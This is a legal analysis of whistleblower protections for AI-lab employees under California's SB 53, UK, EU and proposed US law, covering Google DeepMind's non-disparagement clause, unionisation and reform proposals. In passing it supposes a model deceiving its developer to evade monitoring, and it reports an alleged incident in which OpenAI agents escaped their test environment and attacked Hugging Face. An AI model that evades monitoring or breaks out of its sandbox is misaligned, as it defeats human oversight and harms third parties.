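SB 53 requires every frontier developer to tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying notices in the workplace or by giving them written notice every year. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) overstates this as a duty to notify all employees in writing every year. The notices could still correct some of the false beliefs about void contract terms that Prescott and Starr found among American workers.

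### What happens to a ban on criticism

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. The ban on enforcement also covers contracts signed before 2026. As with section 43J, the rest of the contract stays in force. An employee who had signed a clause like Google's could report a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, but SB 53 wouldn't protect her if she called the company reckless in an interview.

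British law can protect a disclosure made after the job ends, but SB 53 may not. SB 53 refers to a "covered employee" and doesn't mention former employees, the people a lifetime clause is designed to bind. A court could interpret the term to include them, because judges must construe SB 53 liberally.

Another Californian law, the Silenced No More Act, partly fills the gap. Since 2022, it has required any non-disparagement clause that restricts what employees say about workplace conditions to exempt statements about unlawful acts in the workplace. The exemption applies whoever hears the information, so it can cover a newspaper interview. The Act is aimed mainly at harassment and discrimination, but its wording extends to other conduct that the employee has reason to believe is unlawful. An employee could argue that this includes breaking a safety framework.

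### Proving retaliation

SB 53 makes retaliation much easier to prove than section 103A of the 1996 Act does. The employee first has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's decision. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have made the same decision anyway for legitimate reasons.

California's Supreme Court explained how this test works in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), a case under the general whistleblowing law. Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, alleged that his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint to the wrong colour so that PPG wouldn't have to buy it back from a shop. He reported this and refused to take part, and PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance. The court held that he didn't have to prove that the poor performance was a pretext. He could win if his reports were one reason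 among several for his dismissal, unless PPG proved that it would have dismissed him anyway. Under section 103A, he would have lost unless his reports were the main reason.

A covered employee can also ask a California court for a temporary injunction. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, which is a lower bar than the one for interim relief in Britain. The judge must also consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up. An appeal doesn't suspend the injunction.

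The National Law Review notes that employees can sue over retaliation, but only the Attorney General can enforce the publishing duties. An employee who wins can recover her legal fees as well as damages, so someone with a strong case is less likely to lose money by suing than in a British tribunal. The separate government penalty for retaliation is only $10,000, which the Institute for Law & AI calls meagre for companies of this size.

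Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the notices and internal channels but criticises the law's unclear remedies and lack of a time limit on claims. California's usual limit for a claim based on a statute is three years. If that limit applies, an employee has much longer to claim than the six months allowed in Britain.

| | SB 53 | Part IVA of the 1996 Act |
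|---|---|---|
| Workers covered | Employees responsible for critical safety risks; other employees can report breaches of law under section 1102.5 | Nearly all workers, including agency staff and many contractors |
| Subject matter | Listed catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety, and four other matters |
| Probability of harm | Foreseeable and material risk | A future danger must be "likely" |
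| Size of harm | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Danger to one person is enough |
| Recipients | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered employees with authority to act | Employer, lawyers, prescribed persons including MPs; anyone else on stricter conditions |
| Press disclosure | Not protected | Sometimes protected |
| Effect on contracts | Developers may not make or enforce terms that prevent protected reports | Terms are void so far as they prevent protected disclosures |
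| Duty to run a channel | Large developers must offer an anonymous one | No general duty |
| Burden of proof in a dismissal case | If the report contributed, the company must prove it would have acted anyway | The disclosure must be the main reason |
| Remedies | Damages, injunctions and legal fees | Uncapped compensation and interim relief, but rarely legal costs |

### The five examples under SB 53

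Suppose the researchers in the five earlier examples worked in California for a large frontier developer.

An employee whose model helps with a biological weapon has a stronger case under SB 53 than under UK law if she is a covered employee. SB 53 lists biological weapons among the risks it covers, and she doesn't have to show that an attack is likely. Her company's best defence would be that the same instructions are already public, which SB 53 excludes but section 43B doesn't. It therefore matters whether the model adds anything to what an attacker could find in a library. If she isn't a covered employee, SB 53 protects her only if the company has also broken a law, for example by ignoring its framework.

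An employee who learns that managers skipped a promised test has the clearest case. She can report it to a manager or a government agency even if she isn't a covered employee. California has no public interest requirement for these reports, so she could even report that a document was published two days late.

The forecast of catastrophe within ten years wouldn't be protected in California either, because it doesn't identify a specific danger and the researcher gave it to a journalist. Disclosing the evidence behind it could have a much stronger claim to protection. If a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so materially increases catastrophic risk, the company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. A covered employee could take the evidence to the Attorney General, and any employee could report that the company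 had missed the deadline.

The military contract is harder to disclose under California law than in Britain. SB 53 excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, which matters if the customer is the Pentagon. It also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The exclusion for federal activity doesn't cover a contract with Israel's government, but the contract's terms alone would not show a catastrophic risk. An employee with evidence of war crimes might use section 1102.5, because war crimes can break federal law, but she would have to report to an agency or a manager. Unlike Part IVA, section 1102.5 also protects an employee who refuses to take part in illegal activity. It wouldn't protect a refusal to do lawful military work.

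The employee whose company misled a regulator can rely on SB 53 if the misleading statement concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, even if the company answered voluntarily. If the failed tests concerned something else, such as privacy, the employee would need to point to another law that the company had broken.

### No reported use so far

No publicly reported lawsuit appears to rely on SB 53's whistleblower protections. The closest case, against Elon Musk's AI company xAI, concerns a firing that took place before SB 53 was in force. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a former engineer, who now heads an AI safety think tank, sued over being fired. A law firm's account, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, names the engineer as Devin Kim and says xAI fired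 Kim in September 2025, days before a planned presentation of safety findings to the company's leaders.

If the same dismissal happened today, Kim's protection under SB 53 would depend largely on whether Kim counted as a covered employee. Kim worked on post-training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training. A company could call this ordinary product development, but Kim could reply that shaping a model's behaviour is one of the main ways to manage its risks.

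SB 53 also largely did not cover the most serious AI incident of 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that hundreds of experimental OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days in July. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their testing environment. Its caption cites unfair competition and nuisance law, not SB 53.

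Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A company can therefore lose control of its agents during a damaging hack and have nothing to report under that heading. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers this gap a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

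A covered employee who noticed the escaped agents early might still have had protection. They could have argued that the agents posed a foreseeable risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack, even though the attack that followed did less damage. California's Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If any of those policies were in its published framework, every employee could have reported the breach.

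The lack of public cases is weak evidence of how many people have used the law. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, and the Attorney General doesn't have to publish anonymised figures on them until 2027.

### Whether a London employee could rely on SB 53

SB 53 doesn't explicitly require a covered employee to work in California. Companies that use workplace notices must inform remote staff too, and the law doesn't specify where those staff live. It also doesn't specify which company must employ a covered employee. A London researcher paid by a British company could therefore argue that Google's American company is a frontier developer, that she manages the risks of its models, and that it retaliated against her.

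A London employee who claimed protection under SB 53 would probably lose. Californian courts presume that the state's laws don't apply to events elsewhere unless the legislature shows it intended them to. A reference to remote workers is weak evidence of that intent, since many of Google's remote workers live in California. In the Institute for Law & AI's view, the state's whistleblowing law protects only employees whose contracts are under Californian law, which would exclude someone on an ordinary London contract.

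In *Campbell v. Arco Marine* (1996), a Californian appeal court refused to apply the state's discrimination law to a sexual harassment claim by a woman from Washington state. She worked on a ship for a company with its headquarters in California, but most of the harassment she alleged took place outside California. A researcher in London who answers to managers in Mountain View is in a similar position.

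A London employee's best argument for relying on Californian law would be that the retaliation happened in California. Some federal judges have let employees from other states bring claims under Californian law when managers in California decided to dismiss them. Google's AI leadership is concentrated in Mountain View, which makes it more likely that managers in California would decide to dismiss London staff. But these rulings mostly concern discrimination and Americans in other states, and a judge might hesitate to apply Californian employment law to a job in another country that has its own whistleblowing statute.

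Time spent working in California would help a London researcher's whistleblowing claim. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the state's Supreme Court applied Californian overtime rules to instructors from Colorado and Arizona for the full days and weeks they had worked in California. By analogy, a researcher whose managers punished her during a six-month posting to Mountain View would have a much better claim than one who had attended a two-day meeting there. The court warned against assuming that every employment law has the same reach, so *Sullivan* doesn't settle when whistleblowing law covers visiting employees.

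Even if a London employee won her case in California, she might struggle to enforce the order. English courts don't ordinarily enforce foreign injunctions, so an order from a judge in San Francisco wouldn't directly compel a British company to give her job back. It could bind the American company, which might then tell the British one to comply.

A London employee can still report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must let members of the public submit reports. SB 53 doesn't limit this to residents. But submitting a report this way doesn't in itself protect her from retaliation, so she would have to rely on the UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 for that.

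### The EU's protection for reports about the AI Act

European Union law is broader than California's. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, and gives some protection to colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and they can report a breach that hasn't happened yet if it is very likely.

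The directive requires most companies with at least 50 workers to run an internal reporting channel, but people can go straight to a public authority. They can go to the press if an authority has failed to take appropriate action in time (usually three months), or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Employers can't remove these rights by contract. If a worker suffers harm after making a report, the employer has to prove that it acted for a different, justified reason.

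The directive covers only reports of breaches of EU law, so it doesn't protect a warning about a danger that the AI Act permits. But the Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to public health and safety, so failing to deal with a dangerous capability may be a breach.

A Google DeepMind researcher in Paris can rely on the French law that implements the directive, but one in London generally can't. She can still use the reporting tool that the EU AI Office opened in November 2025, which accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets officials ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Anonymity would be her main safeguard, because her legal protection would depend on meeting the UK's conditions for disclosure to a foreign regulator.

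Google has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code's safety chapter, signs of a healthy risk culture include telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy each year and not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. A London researcher couldn't sue under the code, but she could cite it when asking Google to publish its whistleblower policy.

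### The proposed federal law

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced with a bipartisan group in May 2025, would protect AI staff throughout the United States, including contractors and former employees. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

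The bill would remove SB 53's 50-person threshold and its list of catastrophes. Its protection could cover reports about a medical chatbot that will probably kill ten patients, or about a flaw that a contractor finds while testing a model. Staff could report to their employer, a regulator, the US Attorney General or Congress, but the bill gives no express protection for telling the press. Anyone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and take the case to federal court if the department hadn't decided it within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, and employers couldn't use a contract to waive them.

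The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it and the president signs it. It doesn't expressly cover work done abroad, so a London researcher who relied on it would face the same objection as the Siemens employee in China who tried to rely on the Dodd-Frank Act.

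## Whether to change the contracts or change the law

Google could end the argument over its non-disparagement clause by deleting it from every contract that still contains it. Former staff could then give opinions about the company, even though Part IVA of the 1996 Act does not protect opinions. But deleting the clause would not help a researcher whose manager ignores her report, or who cannot find a regulator that understands it. Fixing those problems requires changing the law or how Google handles reports.

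### Three ways to change the contracts

If Google deleted the whole clause, current staff would still owe it a duty of loyalty, confidentiality clauses would still protect its secrets, and defamation law would still cover some false statements. Google would mainly lose the power to threaten people over honest criticism that reveals nothing confidential.

A narrower option is to delete only the part that applies after the job ends. Radar Digital reports that Google has already done this for new recruits, but International Business Times UK reports that it "will ease" the terms, so a recent recruit should check her own copy. Deleting only that part would let Google keep control over what its current engineers say about its products. But a researcher would have to resign before she could criticise the company freely, and she would then stop learning about its new models.

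Former staff need a written release and need to know about it. According to Breese, an executive gave Google's assurance to the company's UK staff, but the assurance benefits former staff, who no longer read internal messages. Google could write to each of them.

Google could also add an express right to raise concerns about risk. An invented example might read:

> Nothing in this agreement prevents the Employee from publicly stating a concern about risks from the Company's AI systems, provided that she does not reveal a trade secret.

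Unlike a deletion, this would let a researcher reveal that managers had skipped a safety test, even if that fact was confidential. It would also make it harder for Google to discipline current staff who spoke. But it would help Liguori less than a deletion would, since Google could argue that a contract with a foreign military is not a risk "from the Company's AI systems". Staff who care about both AI safety and military contracts would want the clause deleted as well.

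Google's best objection to such a right is that engineers may stop writing frankly about a model's faults if any colleague can publish what they write. The company could reduce this problem by requiring staff to report internally first and wait 30 days, with an exception for urgent dangers, but someone would have to decide what counts as urgent.

### How OpenAI released its former staff

OpenAI has already released former staff from a similar promise, less than a week after it was reported. On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or mention that the promise existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, which could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

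The chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published company documents containing the provision, some with Altman's signature. By 23 May, OpenAI had told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people who had signed it. It did not release people from mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee.

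Google has been under less pressure than OpenAI because its staff made their promise when they joined and nobody has reported a threat to their shares, whereas OpenAI's employees could see a direct threat to their savings. But changing the contracts is no harder for Google, which also has a standard clause and a list of the people who signed it.

OpenAI's release did not remove every reason for silence. Less than two weeks later, six people from OpenAI signed the Right to Warn letter anonymously, including two who had already left. Kokotajlo signed under his own name, but he had never accepted the non-disparagement clause, so the release does not explain why he did. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that other terms in OpenAI's agreements could deter staff from speaking to regulators. A company that deletes one clause should therefore check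 what the rest of the contract still forbids.

### Whether any other laboratory has so strict a clause

Public statements by Google's two closest rivals support Liguori's claim that no other leading laboratory has such a restrictive clause. OpenAI says it has dropped its clause. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the company had put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. He wrote that it was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. In October 2024 Anthropic committed in its safety framework not to use such terms in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

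Anthropic's commitment is narrower than deleting the clause entirely. It protects a former employee who says the company tests its models badly, but perhaps not one who calls its managers greedy.

Meta is a possible counterexample. In 2017, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook (now Meta), signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause. When she published a critical memoir in March 2025, Meta obtained an emergency order from an arbitrator barring her from promoting it. The MP Louise Haigh told the House of Commons that September that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The publisher had not signed the agreement and kept selling the book, which became a bestseller.

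The Meta case concerns one severance agreement, not the contract that every researcher signs on joining, so it does not disprove Liguori's claim, but it shows that a technology company may enforce an old promise of silence. Neither xAI nor the leading Chinese laboratories publish their contracts. Liguori is probably right about the standard terms at OpenAI and Anthropic, but her claim about the whole industry remains unproven.

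American law may explain part of the difference. The US National Labor Relations Board ruled in 2023 that an employer could break labour law just by offering ordinary employees a severance agreement with a broad ban on disparagement. British employers have faced no equivalent ruling.

### What a union could negotiate

Staff could also try to change the contracts through a union. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at Google DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, which would entitle the union to bargain with the company on behalf of staff. Only CWU members voted, so the result is weak evidence of what the whole London office thinks. The CWU requested recognition jointly with another union, Unite.

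Google refused to recognise the unions but offered talks through Acas. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains that this opened 20 working days for negotiation, which the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body that can order an employer to recognise a union. The committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) shows that Unite and the CWU had made an earlier application concerning Google UK Limited.

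No result of the recognition vote was public by 5 December. On 1 December, Steinhorn said the vote was still to come but gave no date. The organisers hope more than half of the 1,200 staff will take part.

A union no longer needs a high turnout to win a statutory ballot. Since 6 April, it has needed only a simple majority of the votes cast, according to the government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). Before then, at least 40% of the workforce in question also had to vote in favour. In an office of 1,200, that meant at least 480 votes in favour. Now, if only 400 people vote, 201 are enough.

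The organisers' published demands are mostly about military work. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) lists an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military, the return of a commitment not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools, an independent ethics body, and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) says that Google abandoned the weapons commitment in 2025 and that this was a cause of the union drive. Neither list includes the non-disparagement clause, which became a public issue only in the autumn.

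According to the employees Steinhorn interviewed, Google now argues that they may negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, and not over which contracts and technologies they work on. This argument rests on the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992. When the Central Arbitration Committee orders recognition, the employer has to negotiate only about "pay, hours and holidays", unless the two sides agree to add other subjects. The same Act also contains a much broader definition of collective bargaining, which includes all terms and conditions of employment, the allocation of work, and discipline. Parliament deliberately chose the shorter list for compulsory recognition. The minister responsible called it "a minimalist selection" and hoped it would encourage employers and unions to agree on something wider.

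The leading case on the shorter list is the Court of Appeal's *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017). The airline Jet2 had to recognise a pilots' union but refused to discuss most of the union's proposals for drawing up rosters. Jet2 argued that the law covered only core entitlements, such as the number of hours, and only proposals that would give individual pilots contractual rights. The High Court agreed, but the Court of Appeal held that a proposal need only relate to pay, hours or holidays in the ordinary sense of the words. The union could therefore negotiate over the date on which Jet2 published its rosters. It conceded that it could not negotiate over an exclusive lounge for pilots on standby, because a lounge has nothing to do with hours.

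Even on this generous reading, Google appears to be right about what the law can force it to discuss. A ban on criticism does not relate to pay, hours or holidays, and neither does a right to refuse military projects, which concerns the allocation of work. The union might have an argument if a share agreement made part of a researcher's pay conditional on her silence. But the judges in the Jet2 case did not decide whether a share scheme counts as pay.

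Google can agree to discuss more than the law requires, but it doesn't have to accept any proposal, even about pay. The judges stressed that Jet2 could refuse roster changes it thought would damage its business, as long as it negotiated about them. Recognition would therefore give London staff regular meetings with management, but what they achieved would depend on their bargaining power.

DeepMind's staff have quite a lot of bargaining power. Steinhorn reports that the company is so concerned about losing researchers that it has not laid anyone off in years. Liguori told her that the makers of systems like Gemini "cannot afford strikes", though she added that a strike was not close. A union does not need recognition to call a strike, and the legal definition of a trade dispute covers terms of employment and the allocation of work. A union that followed the balloting rules could therefore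 lawfully call a strike over the non-disparagement clause. A strike mainly intended to end the Pentagon contract would be legally riskier, because a court might treat it as a political protest.

Former staff would have no vote and no seat in the negotiations. The union could ask Google to release them from the old clause, but an agreement that changed only current contracts would leave them bound by it.

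Google is also dealing with another union, Prospect. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company will let Prospect recruit at its UK offices, including King's Cross. Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules* notes that the deal came days after new rules on union access to workplaces took effect. Access lets Prospect speak to staff but does not entitle it to bargain for them.

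### Proposals to change UK law

A union agreement at Google would not protect staff at other laboratories, but campaigners and politicians have suggested several changes that would. The table shows what each would require and how far it had got by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who would have to act | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Name an AI body as a prescribed person | Ministers, by order | The April 2026 list had no general AI body; ministers amended the list in June |
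| Add a category for severe risk to section 43B | Parliament | The 2025 Act added only sexual harassment |
| Require employers to investigate disclosures | Parliament | Not in the 2025 Act |
| Create an Office of the Whistleblower | Parliament | A bill introduced in 2022 lapsed in 2023; no such office exists |
| Ban more kinds of silencing term | Parliament | Section 202A will cover harassment and discrimination, but is not yet protecting anyone |
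| Regulate the most powerful AI models | Parliament | Promised in 2024; no such law is in force |

The government accepts that the current framework may not work as well as Parliament intended, but this does not mean it supports any particular reform.

### An expert body to receive reports

Naming the AI Security Institute as a prescribed person would be the quickest legal change, because ministers could do it without a new Act. Researchers could then report to its scientists without meeting the conditions for telling a newspaper.

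The main objection is that AI companies, which give the institute access to models before release, might share less with it if it also received complaints about them. But staff can already take such complaints to the institute in some circumstances, and a company that cut off access after a complaint would look as if it had something to hide. The institute could also keep the team that receives disclosures separate from the team that tests models.

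The change could also make it harder for a researcher to go to the press. If the institute covered every serious AI risk, she could no longer rely on fear of a cover-up to justify telling a journalist first. Parliament could avoid this by letting her rely on that fear whenever the prescribed person had failed to act.

### A category for severe risk

A new category in section 43B could protect information that tends to show a "material risk" of death or serious injury to many people. As under SB 53, a researcher would then not have to argue that the harm was "likely".

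Such a category could narrow the existing ones. Suppose Parliament protected warnings about AI risks that could kill more than 50 people. If a researcher then reported that a medical chatbot would probably kill ten patients, her employer could argue that Parliament had decided which AI dangers qualify for protection, and that the one she reported was too small.

The Jet2 case suggests that this argument could succeed at first and fail on appeal. The High Court treated the broader definition of collective bargaining elsewhere in the Act as a reason to read "pay, hours and holidays" narrowly, but the Court of Appeal applied the words' ordinary meaning. The union brought its claim in August 2014 and won in January 2017, and few researchers could wait that long. Parliament could deal with the risk in advance by adding a sentence to say that the new category does not limit the others.

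The wording could also omit AI. A category for a material risk of mass casualties from any cause would protect a biologist worried about an engineered virus as well as an engineer worried about a model. That would answer the complaint that AI staff do not deserve better protection than everyone else. Employers might object that "material risk" is vague and would protect speculation. But the worker would still have to disclose information and hold a reasonable belief, so a bare prediction of disaster would not be protected.

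### A duty to investigate and an office to enforce it

The whistleblowing charity Protect has campaigned for a law requiring employers to investigate disclosures. This would address the most common complaint from callers to its advice line, that nobody did anything about the problem. The usual objection is that companies would treat the requirement as paperwork. A manager could spend an afternoon on a report about a dangerous model and record that there was no cause for concern.

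But even a poor investigation would leave a written record. A careless answer would strengthen the researcher's case for going to the press later, so the company would have a reason to answer carefully. Parliament could exempt small businesses by applying the duty only to employers with at least 50 workers, the threshold the EU uses for internal reporting channels.

An Office of the Whistleblower would go further. Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, introduced a bill in 2022 to create one. The office would have set standards for handling disclosures, directed investigations, and ordered redress for people who suffered retaliation. Peers debated the bill that December, but the parliamentary session ended before it could become law.

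Such an office could help a researcher who cannot afford a tribunal case that lasts years. Critics say it would duplicate the work of existing regulators and, as a general office, would know little about any one industry. That lack of expertise matters especially for AI, where an official might need weeks to understand a test result. The office could ask the AI Security Institute for help, but would then depend on how quickly the institute answered. Supporters can reply that workers already struggle to choose the right recipient from a long list, and that officials are better able than a frightened employee to work out who should handle a report.

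### A wider ban on silencing terms

None of these reforms would protect a former employee who says only that Google disgusts her. Parliament could protect her by making non-disparagement clauses void once the job ends, whatever the subject of the criticism. This rule would be much easier to understand than section 43J, so it might do more to reassure people who obey terms that no court would enforce.

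Confidentiality clauses benefit some workers, because an employer will pay more to settle a dispute if both sides agree not to discuss it. A total ban would remove that option. Parliament could exempt settlements that a worker reaches with independent legal advice after a dispute has arisen. Google's clause would not qualify, because staff accepted it before any dispute arose.

Unlike section 202A, a new ban would also have to cover old contracts, or it would not protect the people who started this dispute. Companies could object that Parliament should not rewrite agreements they have already made. SB 53 offers a compromise, because it stops companies from enforcing certain old terms in future but does not punish them for having written those terms.

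### The promised AI bill

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that July but did not name a bill. Ministers postponed the legislation in 2025.

An AI law could help whistleblowers even if it never mentioned them. If it required companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, for example, a researcher who learned that managers had skipped a test could report a breach of British law. She would not have to prove that the model was dangerous or rely on a Californian statute. If the law also created a regulator, it would be an obvious body for ministers to add to the list of prescribed persons. How much the law helped her would depend on how strict its duties were, and the companies would lobby to weaken them. Google can delete the clause without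 waiting for that bill.
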